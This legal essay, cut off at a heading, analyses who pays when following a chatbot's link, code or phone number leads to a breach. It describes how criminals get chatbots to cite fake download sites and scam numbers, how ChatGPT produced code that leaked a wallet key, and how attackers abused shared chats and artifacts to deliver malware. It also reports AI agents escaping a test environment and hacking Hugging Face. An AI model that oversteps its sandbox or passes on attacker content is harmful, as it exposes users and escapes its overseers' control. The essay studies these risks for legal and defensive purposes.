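# Who should pay when following an AI recommendation leads to a security breach

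## Who could bear the loss, and on what legal grounds

People ask chatbots, coding assistants and AI search tools which link to open, which program to install and which setting to change. Some answers are wrong, and some lead to traps set by criminals. Anyone who follows these answers can lose control of a device, an account, money or data. The law on who pays for such losses is new, and most of it comes from older rules about carelessness, defective products and bad advice.

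### The parties

Suppose a bookkeeper at a small dental practice needs a free program to join scanned invoices into one PDF. She asks the chatbot built into her browser, opens the link in its answer, and finds what looks like the home page of a well-known program. The program she downloads joins PDFs, but it also copies the login tokens stored in her browser. By evening a stranger controls her work email account, which holds the invoices of several hundred patients. The practice pays a security firm to clean up, and some patients start to receive fraudulent bills.

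| Party | In the example | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Whoever built the fake page and the program | Left other people's accounts alone |
| Model provider | The company that trained the model behind the chatbot | Tested the model on requests for downloads, and trained it to give official addresses or admit doubt |
| Integrator | The browser company, which built the model into its product | Checked each link against lists of malicious sites before showing it |
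| Platform | The service that hosted the fake page, or the search engine that listed it | Screened new pages and removed this one after the first complaint |
| User | The bookkeeper | Compared the address with the program's real one, or asked a colleague |
| Deployer | The dental practice, which uses the AI tool in its work | Blocked unapproved programs and kept patients' records out of email |
| Third parties | The patients | Nothing |

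Five of the seven parties could have prevented the loss with a modest precaution, and the loss could have happened without any of them being reckless. Economists would look for the least-cost avoider, the party whose precaution would have cost the least. One company can also hold several roles. Google trains the Gemini models, builds the Chrome browser and runs a search engine, so it could fill three rows of the table.

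Lawyers divide the chain in slightly different ways. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of barristers, other lawyers and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a non-binding statement on liability for AI harms in July 2026. According to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the Taskforce lists data providers, foundation model developers, application developers, hosting suppliers, users and affected third parties. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) note in *Whose Risks Count?* that under the EU's AI Act, a person who uses an AI system privately is not a deployer. If the bookkeeper had asked the same thing privately, there would have been one fewer party to sue. Like the patients, people harmed in AI incidents are often not the system's users, according to earlier research that Allmendinger and colleagues review.

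The attacker deserves most of the blame but seldom pays. Victims usually cannot identify the attacker. An identified attacker may be abroad, with money a local court cannot reach, and suing would cost far more than one lost account is worth. Large companies do sometimes sue. The Washington Examiner's *Google sues suspected AI scam network* (2026) describes a suit that Google brought in New York against an alleged criminal operation based in China. Google accuses the operation of selling a ready-made phishing service, responsible for more than a million scam websites, with help from AI tools that included Google's own Gemini. A dental practice cannot afford such a suit, so the dispute over who pays is left to parties who are easy to find but only partly to blame.

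### The legal terms

If two parties have a contract, it is the starting point for deciding which of them bears the loss. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that the taskforce expects contracts to remain the main way of dividing losses along an AI supply chain, subject to the ordinary limits on what a contract can exclude. The bookkeeper probably accepted the browser's terms of use, and such terms commonly disclaim the accuracy of AI output. The patients did not agree to any terms, so they need a legal ground that does not depend on a contract.

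The usual legal ground is *negligence*. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person in that position, and thereby caused foreseeable harm. A claimant suing the browser company would argue that a reasonable company checks a download link before displaying it, and that a check would have caught this one.

On the taskforce's reading, English law makes that argument easier against some defendants than others. Enyo Law reports that responsibility for foreseeable harm will often fall on a careless user, or on a company that built an application for one narrow purpose. The developer of a general-purpose model is less exposed, because it can't foresee every use that others make of the model. That may help a model provider less in this case, since a request to a chatbot for a free program is easy to foresee. The browser company could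 also be exposed, because browsers update themselves often and the taskforce thinks software updates could support a duty of care on an application developer, a view the law firm A&O Shearman finds surprising.

Negligence is *fault-based*, so the victim bears the loss if nobody was careless. Under *strict liability*, a claimant need only prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, however careful the maker was. Countries differ on whether strict liability covers chatbots. In England it currently covers AI only inside physical products such as robots, Whittaker explains, because pure software is unlikely to count as "goods", though the Law Commission plans to review the point. In the United States, the term "strict liability" can mislead. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a newsletter essay, points out that the influential 1998 restatement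 of American product law moved design defects to a test that weighs risk against utility, which is closer to negligence. A chatbot's tendency to offer unchecked links looks like a matter of design, so an American claimant might have to argue about reasonable care under both negligence and strict liability.

*Negligent misrepresentation* is liability for carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss as a result. It fits bad advice better than product law does, but the statement must come from somebody with legal personality, which an AI system lacks. In England, Whittaker writes, a company will generally be liable if it held out the chatbot as communicating on its behalf. That plainly covers an airline's chatbot quoting the airline's own fares. It is much less clear that it covers a browser company's chatbot discussing a third party's PDF program,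 and Enyo Law adds that no English authority has yet settled whether an AI can make a statement on anyone's behalf.

Most losses from a security breach, such as clean-up bills, diverted payments and days without work, are *pure economic loss*, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. Courts hesitate to award it for ordinary carelessness and commonly require a special relationship between the parties, such as that of adviser and client, so a claim can fail before the court considers fault. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) finds that India's Consumer Protection Act excludes commercial and economic loss from the "harm" covered by product liability. The Act also excludes services that are free of charge, so it may not cover a free chatbot at all.

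A *safe harbor* frees an intermediary from liability for content that other people made, sometimes only if it removes the content once it knows of the problem. The host of the fake page has the most obvious claim to this protection. Any claim by the browser company is disputable, because the attacker made the page but the company's own product generated the sentence recommending it.

*Comparative fault*, which English lawyers call contributory negligence, reduces a victim's damages in proportion to the victim's own carelessness. If a court put a quarter of the blame on the bookkeeper, she would recover three quarters of her loss. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce as saying that comparative fault "can reduce but not extinguish liability for harm". One of the taskforce's examples is a user who ignores warnings from the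 AI system. Commercial users are more likely than private ones to have their damages reduced, so the practice faces a greater risk of a reduction than the bookkeeper would have faced at home.

When several defendants are responsible for the same loss, *joint and several liability* allows the victim to collect the whole sum from any one of them, usually the one with money. That defendant may then have *recourse*, a right to recover some or all of the payment from the others, but must absorb the share of any who are bankrupt or out of reach. Under *several liability*, each defendant owes only its own portion, and the victim bears any share that can't be collected. When the attacker will never pay, the choice between these rules can affect who bears the loss more than any finding about who was careless.

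### Advice and autonomous action

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on keeping prediction, recommendation, decision and execution separate. In the example, the chatbot made a recommendation, and the bookkeeper decided to follow it and ran the program herself. An AI agent, which carries out steps on a computer by itself, can do all of this with nobody watching.

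The best-known lawsuits of 2026 about AI and hacking concern agents. In the summer, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On September 29, the legal nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco, relying in part on a California statute in force since January. The statute, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". In November, California's attorney general also sued. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of endangering state and private computer systems and stonewalling investigations.

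Neither suit is likely to clarify much about the dental practice's case. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that the nonprofit wants an injunction against further unauthorised access, so a win would change OpenAI's conduct but would not decide who bears a loss. The California statute, at least in the words quoted, removes the excuse that the AI acted alone, which a browser company would have no reason to use because its lawyers would blame the bookkeeper.

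To prove factual causation, a claimant normally has to show that the loss would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. If the fake page also stood at the top of the ordinary search results, the bookkeeper might have found it without the chatbot. Evidence of what the chatbot displayed, and why, may be hard to get because the same request can produce a different answer the next day. Enyo Law also warns that the reasoning between input and output may not be recoverable afterwards. However, Whittaker notes that an English court may ask whether a party "materially contributed" to the damage instead of applying the but-for test rigidly.

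The bookkeeper's decision to open the link matters most to legal causation. When another person makes a free and informed choice between the defendant's mistake and the harm, a court may treat that choice as the real cause and not hold the defendant liable. The bookkeeper's choice was free, but it was hardly informed. She opened the link because the chatbot offered it, and people use such a product in order to act on its answers, so it would be odd if her reliance cleared the company. In a negligent misrepresentation claim, she has to prove that she relied on the statement, so her click is part of her case. It can still count against her as comparative fault.

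The weight given to a user's decision should depend on what she was able to see. Anyone who looks can see a misspelt web address. But a line of code in a terminal window means nothing to most people, so a person who pastes one in at a chatbot's suggestion exercises little judgment of her own. She exercises even less when a coding assistant shows her a command and waits for her to click "approve". The command still counts as advice because a person decides whether to run it, but some users will click without reading.

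The taskforce's rules lead to opposite answers here. Pinsent Masons quotes the taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm that an AI causes when acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. If a bad actor misuses an AI, liability is unlikely unless the system was obviously dangerous or the defendant should have used a power to prevent the misuse and didn't. A followed recommendation fits neither rule well, because the chatbot did not act and the attacker may never have interacted with it directly, having only put up a page and waited for the chatbot to find it. The dispute would then be over how far the defendant should have foreseen the attacker's crime.

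### What courts have decided

No court appears to have decided a claim for a security breach caused by following an AI recommendation, and no pending claim of exactly that kind had come to light by early December 2026. There may be one, since small claims and private settlements leave few public traces. More broadly, Whittaker says that very few cases about AI liability of any sort have reached the English courts, and Kumar and colleagues know of no AI-related consumer case in India.

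The closest decision is *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small Canadian case in which a British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. In the barristers' magazine article, Wong treats it as the only authority directly on whether a company owes its customers a duty of care for a chatbot's misstatements, and calls the basic question "entirely open". The case is only partly analogous to that of the dental practice, because Air Canada's chatbot gave information about the airline's own product and no criminal intervened between the answer and the loss.

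One pending suit, reported by Daily Journal, resembles the security breach scenario in one respect, because the plaintiff acted on what ChatGPT gave her. The plaintiff, a business owner, says ChatGPT's faulty confidentiality agreements left her intellectual property exposed. She accuses OpenAI of failing to warn customers that ChatGPT's advice is unreliable and of negligently and intentionally misrepresenting what the model can do. The misrepresentation claim concerns how OpenAI described its product, so even if she wins on it, the ruling might not settle who is liable for a single piece of bad advice.

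Most other American suits against chatbot companies concern suicide, violence and delusion. The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026) reports that most of the cases over GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since retired, are now grouped in a California state court as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". They could settle legal questions that also matter to a hacking victim. An essay from AEI, a Washington think tank, lists the open disputes: whether a chatbot is a product or a service that delivers speech, how to prove that it caused a person's actions, and whether the First Amendment protects its output, a protection that would probably defeat most such claims. The American Law Institute, whose restatements many American judges follow, has been working since October 2024 on principles for assigning responsibility for AI harm.

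Until a court hears a case about a breach caused by following an AI recommendation, the legal answer has to be drawn by analogy. The closest sources are a German judgment on Google's AI-written search summaries, the EU's new rules on defective products, the rules for dividing losses when someone is tricked into making a bank payment, and two rival bills in the United States Senate. The incidents also help, because they show what each party knew and could have done before the harm.

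## Chatbots that linked users to fake download sites

In May 2026, Microsoft described a criminal campaign much like the one that caught the bookkeeper. The attackers built fake home pages for six free programs: CrystalDiskInfo, HWMonitor, Display Driver Uninstaller, FurMark, K-Lite Codec Pack and PDFgear. People who want such programs often own powerful graphics cards, and the attackers wanted to use those cards to mine cryptocurrency. Microsoft has linked more than 150 malicious domains to the campaign since March 2026.

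The attackers reached victims by manipulating search rankings so that their pages appeared near the top of ordinary search results. In April 2026, Microsoft also saw reports that chatbots had offered links to the attackers' domains when people asked where to download software.

Microsoft wrote only that users "may have been directed" to the sites by chatbots. Its supporting evidence came from VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, whose records pointed to a chatbot as a possible source of visits. Microsoft also reproduced one chatbot answer containing such links, but called it illustrative and not a sign of a systemic issue with any AI service. It did not name the chatbot or estimate how many victims came from one. The Hacker News, retelling Microsoft's account, reported as fact that AI tools were sending users to the sites. A court would want better evidence, ideally a victim's saved chat.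 Microsoft also isn't neutral, since it sells security software and runs its own chatbot, Copilot.

The download contained the genuine program and one hostile file. Starting the program also loaded the hostile file, which silently installed ScreenConnect, a legitimate product that IT staff use to control computers remotely. The attackers used ScreenConnect to install their mining software, and could have used the same access to steal data or plant ransomware. The miner paused whenever the owner was using the computer, so there was little to notice.

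A home user's one good chance to avoid the infection was therefore to check the web address carefully before downloading. The search engine or chatbot could have withheld the link. Dynu, a domain service whose infrastructure the attackers used, could have shut down the addresses that delivered the files. A system administrator could have switched on a Windows rule that stops programs from running unless they are common enough, old enough or on a trusted list. According to Microsoft, customers with such rules could stop the attack in its first stages.

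### A trader's wallet and a traveller's credit card

The best-documented loss happened in November 2024, when a trader asked ChatGPT for a script to buy tokens on pump.fun, a trading site on the Solana blockchain. The trader later published the whole conversation, and Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the incident in *Scam2Prompt*. The first scripts were harmless. But pump.fun has no official interface for automated trading, and when the trader insisted on buying there, ChatGPT wrote code that sent the private key controlling the money in the trader's wallet to a fraudulent service. The code had errors, so the trader spent several more rounds with ChatGPT getting it to work. Within 30 minutes of running it, the trader had lost about $2,500.

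Accounts differ on where ChatGPT found the service. Chen and colleagues treat the case as an example of scam material absorbed in training. An editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk* points out that the trader's screenshot shows a list of sources, which suggests a live web search. The dates favour a search, because the fraudulent domain was two months old, too new for the training data of the OpenAI models that Chen and colleagues tested. A live search would weaken OpenAI's legal position, because a company that fetches a page to answer a question can check the age of the page's domain when it does so.

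The second case involved a phone number instead of a link. Alex Rivlin, a business owner, wanted to book a shuttle for a Royal Caribbean cruise and called the number in Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary above the search results. An impostor answered and took his card details. The fraudulent charges came to $768, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1187*. Reporters then found the same number listed for Disney and Princess cruises in both Google and ChatGPT, according to TechSpot's *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers*. Android Authority's *Think twice about using numbers supplied by Google's AI Overviews* (2025) mentions other people's similar experiences with false numbers for Southwest and British Airways.

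Google said it had acted on several of the numbers and was working on "rarer queries like these". OpenAI said many of the pages behind the false number appeared to have gone, and that ChatGPT can take time to reflect such changes. Both replies appear in a Washington Post article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. They suggest that the companies remove false numbers after someone reports them, which was too late to help Rivlin.

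### How often chatbots give bad links

Netcraft, which sells phishing-site removal, has twice tested the login links that AI models give. *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* (mid-2025) covers OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models without web search, and *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (June 2026) covers four chatbots that search the web. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) describes a shopping test run in September 2026 by Podqi, which protects brands against counterfeits. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides the widest comparison with ordinary search engines.

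| Test | What the testers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Netcraft, 2025 | Where to log in to 50 brands | 33 of the 97 domains suggested did not belong to the brand: 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive, and 5 belonged to unrelated businesses |
| Netcraft, June 2026 | How to reach the login pages of large banks and retailers | 1.7% of 2,905 answers contained a malicious link, as did 0.28% of all 20,706 links |
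| Podqi, September 2026, reported by Antipov | Where to buy 151 brands | About 9% of 6,795 answers contained a risky site: 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT, 4% for Gemini |
| Zhang and colleagues, summer 2025 | 55,936 queries, most of them built from trending topics | 0.23% to 0.34% of the domains that AI search tools cited were malicious, against 0.23% for Google and 0.42% for Bing |

These percentages measure different things. None of the wrong domains in Netcraft's first test led to a criminal's site at the time, although anyone could have registered the unclaimed ones and put up a fake login page. In its second test, the links led to live malicious sites. The first link in one Copilot answer went to a fake login page for the bank Wells Fargo.

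Podqi defines "risky" broadly, including abandoned domains and sellers of suspected knock-offs, and it counts answers that mention a site only to warn about it. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that 57% of the risky answers recommended the site, which works out to roughly 5% of all answers. Risky sites appeared most often in answers to questions about a brand's regional shops, at 16%. The overall rate fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds in the same month, so even recent figures may soon be out of date. Netcraft and Podqi both sell protection against the problem they measured.

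Some much higher figures come from stress tests. In *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) found risky content in 47% of answers from seven AI search tools, but they built their queries from the keywords of known malicious sites. Chen and colleagues got code with malicious addresses from seven 2025 models in 12.9% to 47.3% of attempts, using 1,377 prompts chosen because they had already drawn such code from four older models. A claimant's lawyer might quote these figures as the odds an ordinary user faces, but Chen and colleagues explicitly warn against reading theirs that way.

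In mid-2026, probably 1% to 2% of leading chatbots' answers to login questions contained a malicious link. The risk to any one person is small, but a service that answers millions of questions could still give out many malicious links. None of the four tests in the table focused on software downloads, so the rate for the kind of request in Microsoft's report is unknown.

### Whether the provider owes a duty

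Suppose a victim of the fake PDFgear site saved the chat and sues the company behind the chatbot. With ChatGPT or Gemini, that company is both model provider and integrator, so there is no dispute over which of two firms should have checked the link. The victim first has to show that the company owed a duty of care.

The company might rely on *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two readers of a mushroom guide had picked and eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court in California held that the publisher had no duty to check what its author had written. A chatbot company could argue that it also passes on other people's information. But the comparison is strained, because Putnam sold every reader the same book, written by someone else, whereas a chatbot composes an answer for one person and chooses which link to include.

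The type of loss also matters. A graphics card worn out by mining is arguably damaged property, so the victim could sue under the ordinary rules of negligence. Rivlin's card charges and the trader's emptied wallet look like pure economic loss. In England, the leading case on careless advice that causes such loss is *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), in which the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, accepted that an adviser can owe a duty by taking on responsibility for the advice. The bank still won because it had given its reference "without responsibility". Chatbots carry similar disclaimers, but these may not be enough against consumers. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), the same court refused to let a surveyor rely on a disclaimer against the buyer of a modest house.

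A company seems most likely to owe a duty when someone asks its consumer chatbot for a specific official link, number or download, because the company invites such questions and knows that people will act on the answers. A duty to verify every address in generated code would be much harder to establish.

### What reasonable care would require

American judges often compare the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote this as a formula in which a defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. A chatbot that offers download links could have three obvious precautions.

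The cheapest precaution is to check each link against a reputation list, such as those from Google Safe Browsing and VirusTotal, before showing it. Chen and colleagues consider this check the necessary solution, and when they wrote, they knew of no production model that applied it to generated code. Even if nobody in the industry runs the check, that isn't a full defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios even though few tugs carried them.

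Lists miss new sites, however. Chen and colleagues found 62 scam domains that were missing from a major list, some of them probably active for more than a year. Their experiments can't show how well a lookup would work in practice. The researchers counted a link as malicious only if one of three detection services flagged it, so checking links with the same services would catch every case by definition.

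Checking a domain's age would help with the newest sites. It would have flagged the trader's two-month-old service and probably many of the 150 domains in Microsoft's report. Honest new businesses also have new domains, so a sensible response to a young domain would be to warn the user, or to check the page more closely if it offers a program or asks for a password.

The third precaution is to keep verified official addresses for common requests. Banks, cruise lines and makers of popular utilities rarely change theirs. This would work well for the login questions in Netcraft's tests, but it would do little for small brands. In Podqi's test, answers about small brands were roughly twice as likely to include risky links as answers about well-known ones.

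Telling the model to be careful is a weaker measure. When Chen and colleagues gave a GPT-4o agent web search and told it to check every address, it still produced malicious ones for 29% of the stress-test prompts, down from 50%. General-purpose safety filters did even worse. One from OpenAI flagged none of 3,452 malicious outputs.

The strict screening defence that Luo and colleagues built dealt with about 83% of high-risk answers but also labelled 34% of harmless links as malicious. Few people would keep using a search tool that rejected a third of harmless links, so a court should ask for a lookup, an age check and a visible warning before it asks for refusals.

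Differences between products would help a claimant. Asked the same questions, Perplexity showed risky shops almost four times as often as Gemini, so a lower rate was evidently achievable. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports a test in which a marketing agency added an invented company to simulated search results. Six of nine models recommended it in at least 94% of runs, while the newest, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, consistently left it out and explained why. A provider that sells an older or cheaper model would have to justify giving its users less care.

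### Proof that carelessness caused the loss

The claimant has to show, among other things, that the chatbot's answer led to the download. A saved conversation and the browser's history would usually be enough to prove this, and the trader published the chat and an account of the theft.

The claimant must also show that the missing precaution would have prevented the loss. If the fake PDFgear site had gone up that morning and wasn't on any list yet, the company's failure to check the lists did not cause the infection. The claimant would instead need to rely on the company's failure to check the domain's age. The case could depend on when each detection service first flagged the domain.

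As in the bookkeeper's case, the company could also argue that an ordinary search would have led to the same trap. Findings by Zhang and colleagues give this argument some support. When different engines returned malicious domains for the same query, many of the domains were the same, and AI tools did not cite malicious domains at a higher rate than Bing. In the campaign Microsoft reported, the attackers had also manipulated ordinary search results. But this evidence shows only that the victim might have found the fake page without the chatbot. A page of ten search results often lists the genuine site beside the fake one, while a chatbot that presents one link as the answer gives the user nothing to compare it with. A court would have to decide which link the victim would have clicked in an ordinary search.

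### When the attacker's crime excuses the provider

All these cases involve a thief, and courts sometimes hold that a stranger's deliberate crime ends the defendant's responsibility. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set fire to an empty cinema and the fire damaged neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords rejected the neighbours' claim against the cinema's owners, who hadn't known of earlier attempts to start fires there. English law imposes no general duty to stop strangers from doing damage.

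Courts take a different view if the defendant was careless because they exposed someone to crime. The leading American statement of this rule is section 449 of the Second Restatement of Torts, which the American Law Institute published in 1965. Under section 449, if a defendant was negligent partly because a third person was likely to act in a certain way, the defendant is still liable for the harm that act causes, even if it is a crime. The English Court of Appeal had already applied the idea in *Stansbie v Troman* (1948). A decorator left alone in a house went out for wallpaper without locking the door, and a thief took the owner's jewellery. The decorator had to pay because theft was the risk that made it careless to leave the door unlocked.

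A company that doesn't screen download links resembles the decorator more than the cinema's owners. Malicious sites are the reason for screening links, so their existence can hardly excuse a failure to screen. But the decorator already owed his customer a contractual duty, so this reasoning helps only a claimant who has established that the company owed them a duty. The company might also claim a safe harbor for hosted content.

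The attacker's crime would be a good defence for the chatbot's company if the chatbot had given PDFgear's real address an hour after criminals broke into the site. The case is harder when the chatbot gives a wrong address that is harmless at the time but becomes dangerous a week later, after a criminal registers it. The 28 unclaimed or inactive domains that Netcraft found carried that risk, as do the package names that coding tools invent. A company that knows criminals look for such openings can foresee the crime, even though it happens after the chatbot's mistake.

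### The date from which the risk was foreseeable

A claimant only has to prove that the company foresaw this general kind of harm, not this exact website, and dated public warnings can help prove that. On August 20, Ovide (2024) reported in *Don't trust Google for customer service numbers. It might be a scam* that Google was highlighting impostors' phone numbers, and that people who knew the system well had planted a false one in about 22 minutes. Google can't plausibly say that it was surprised by Rivlin's case a year later.

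The trader's loss became public in November 2024, which put OpenAI on notice about fraudulent services in generated code. Luo and colleagues reported their findings to the AI search companies they had tested, including OpenAI and Perplexity, and published them in early 2025. Netcraft ran its first login test that summer. By July 3, 2025, ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency team, had repeated the warning in *Experts Warn of New Phishing Threats Using LLMs* (2025).

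It is therefore reasonable to expect any company that offers a general chatbot to have foreseen this risk by July 2025 at the latest, or earlier if researchers or victims had told it directly. Microsoft's May 2026 report came too late to make the April infections foreseeable, but they were foreseeable without it. Foreseeability doesn't prove carelessness, since a company can know of a risk, take sensible steps and still miss a site.

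### How much of the loss the user should bear

Users could read the same warnings, so the company will say that a careful person would have checked. Comparative fault depends on what a reasonable person in the user's position would do, and research suggests most people check very little. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that when Google showed an AI summary, people clicked a source link inside it on about 1% of visits. Someone who wants a download has to click anyway, so the finding applies more directly to people checking a statement, but it suggests that few treat an AI answer as a lead to follow up.

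*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) also supports this, with a randomised experiment in which people researched products using either a search engine or an AI search tool. The AI users were faster and about as accurate on routine questions, but they relied too heavily on the tool when it was wrong. When the researchers coloured the doubtful parts of an answer, people caught many more errors. So users can check answers when the product shows them where to look, and the company controls whether it does. Links to sources don't have the same effect. Studies reviewed by Zhang and colleagues found that citations raise users' trust, and that people respond to the number of citations even when these don't support the answer.

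When a company designs a product for the public and knows how the public uses it, it is hard to blame one customer for using it the way most people do. Moneywise reports that a German court held Google responsible for its AI summaries because almost nobody clicks through to verify them. Still, common behaviour isn't automatically reasonable, and a court could decide that nearly everyone is careless.

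The three victims differ widely in how much they were at fault. Rivlin had looked for the number in the cruise line's app without success, and people normally give card details to companies they call, so his compensation should be reduced little or not at all. A home user who downloads the fake PDFgear might reasonably lose a small share for ignoring an odd web address. The trader could have noticed during several rounds of debugging that the script sent a private key to an unknown service, which anyone who automates crypto trading should know never to do. The trader might recover nothing in American states that bar claimants who were at least half to blame, or in those that bar claimants who were more than half to blame.

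A system administrator who installs the fake HWMonitor on an office network should bear more of the loss than a home user who installs it. Administrators know that criminals imitate such tools. They can check a program's digital signature, test it on an isolated machine first, or switch on the Windows rule described above. Part of their job is to protect people who can't do these things. The reduction in damages would normally fall on the employer, because the law generally attributes an employee's carelessness at work to the company that brings the claim.

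Users can reasonably reply that they had asked the chatbot to do the checking. One question in Netcraft's first test asked for a brand's official login page and added, "I want to make sure I'm on the right site." Someone who asks that is already trying to verify the site. In Podqi's test, Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and vouched for its goods. It would be strange for a company to give that assurance and then blame the customer for relying on it.

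English law gives this reply some support. In *Gran Gelato v Richcliff* (1992), a landlord's solicitors gave a careless answer to a question about a lease, and the tenant made no further inquiries. The judge refused to reduce the tenant's damages for this because the tenant had relied on the answer, as the landlord intended.

The reply applies only to what the user asked the chatbot to do. Someone who requests the official download page has delegated the choice of address to the chatbot, and shouldn't lose much for trusting it. The trader asked for a working script, but that request didn't make it sensible to hand over the key to the wallet. An administrator can also delegate the search for a program, but still has a duty to the employer to test it as a professional would before installing it.

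## Malicious instructions in publicly shared AI chats

People sometimes follow AI recommendations that someone else prompted. On December 5, 2025, the security firm Huntress examined an infected Mac whose owner had searched Google for "Clear disk space on macOS". Links to two conversations appeared near the top of the results, one on ChatGPT's website and one on the website of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Criminals had led both chatbots to write instructions that looked helpful but contained a harmful command, and had then published the conversations using the chatbots' own sharing features. The owner opened the ChatGPT conversation, pasted the command into Terminal (the Mac's program for typed commands), and entered a password when asked.

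The command installed AMOS, a program that steals saved passwords, browser logins and cryptocurrency wallets. According to Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*, the Mac showed no warning because its built-in check on downloaded apps doesn't inspect typed commands. The web address also looked right because the page was on chatgpt.com.

Accounts differ on whether the criminals paid for their place in the results. Huntress first described manipulated search rankings, while Engadget's *Hackers tricked ChatGPT, Grok and Google into helping them install malware* mentions a sponsored link and Malwarebytes' *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (2025) blames Google ads. Payment seems likely because the links appeared above the ordinary results, where Google puts advertisements, and Huntress' later article *The AI Attack Surface* compares the case to another that used sponsored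 results. The security company Kaspersky (2025) found a similar campaign that month that definitely used paid Google ads. Its operators got ChatGPT to write a fake installation guide, then trimmed the conversation to leave only the instructions, so visitors to the page can't see what the criminals typed to get them.

The method spread to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* describes one group that bought Google ads from April to June 2026. The ads first led to fake download pages on a free hosting service. In May the group switched to shared Claude conversations, some presented as Apple Support guides, which drew more than 600 visits. Trend Micro counted visits, so the number of infections is unknown.

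In July 2026, criminals imitated the download page for Claude's desktop app using a public "artifact", a small web page that a user makes with Claude and publishes on Anthropic's site. IT Security Guru's *FakeAgent Campaign* (2026) reports that people who searched Bing for the app saw an ad leading to the real claude.ai domain, and that the campaign compromised at least 29 organisations on July 21 and 22. The download was SectopRAT, malware that steals information. According to TechRadar's *Hackers hid dangerous malware on a page hidden in Anthopic's Claude.ai domain*, the page had more than 7,000 views before Anthropic removed it. Huntress kept finding infections from the same download address through August.

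| Contributor | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Prompted the chatbots, published the conversations and promoted them | Made the fake download page and bought the ad |
| Model that wrote the text | ChatGPT and Grok | Claude, though how much of the wording the attacker dictated is unknown |
| Host of the page | OpenAI and xAI | Anthropic |
| Search engine | Google, which probably sold the placement | Microsoft's Bing, which sold the ad |
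| User | Pasted a command and typed a password | Downloaded and ran a program |

The users did little that looks careless. People learn in security training to check for misspelt addresses and browser warnings, and there were none. The artifact carried a notice that its content was "user-generated and unverified", which might justify a small reduction in damages. But someone who believes they are on Anthropic's official download page has little reason to read such a notice.

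Victims can't recover their losses from the attackers, so they would seek compensation from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Microsoft. In the United States, all four companies would probably consider the same defence first.

### What Section 230 protects

Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996. Its central sentence forbids treating the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information provided by "another information content provider" (official text on GovInfo). The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information.

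Courts have turned this sentence into a three-part test, which the federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, set out in *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009). The defence works only if:

1. the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service;
2. the claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the harmful information; and
3. somebody else provided that information.

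Websites, search engines and chatbots easily meet the first condition. Most complaints about screening meet the second, because courts regard deciding what to show, keep or remove as a publisher's work. The third is difficult for AI companies, because a company that helped to create the harmful content can't use the defence, even if a criminal created most of it. Since *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), however, the Ninth Circuit has required a "material contribution" to whatever makes the content unlawful, so a website doesn't lose the defence by correcting the spelling in a fraudulent post.

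The defendant has to prove a Section 230 defence, so a plaintiff can survive an early motion to dismiss by alleging facts that, if true, would defeat that defence. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Meta tried to appeal immediately after a judge refused to dismiss claims over its social networks' effects on young people. The Ninth Circuit held in August 2026 that Section 230 is a defence to liability and gives no right to avoid being sued, so Meta has to wait for a final judgment. Surviving a motion to dismiss now helps plaintiffs more, because the company may have to hand over documents and go through a trial before it can appeal, which gives it a reason to settle.

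### The hosted page

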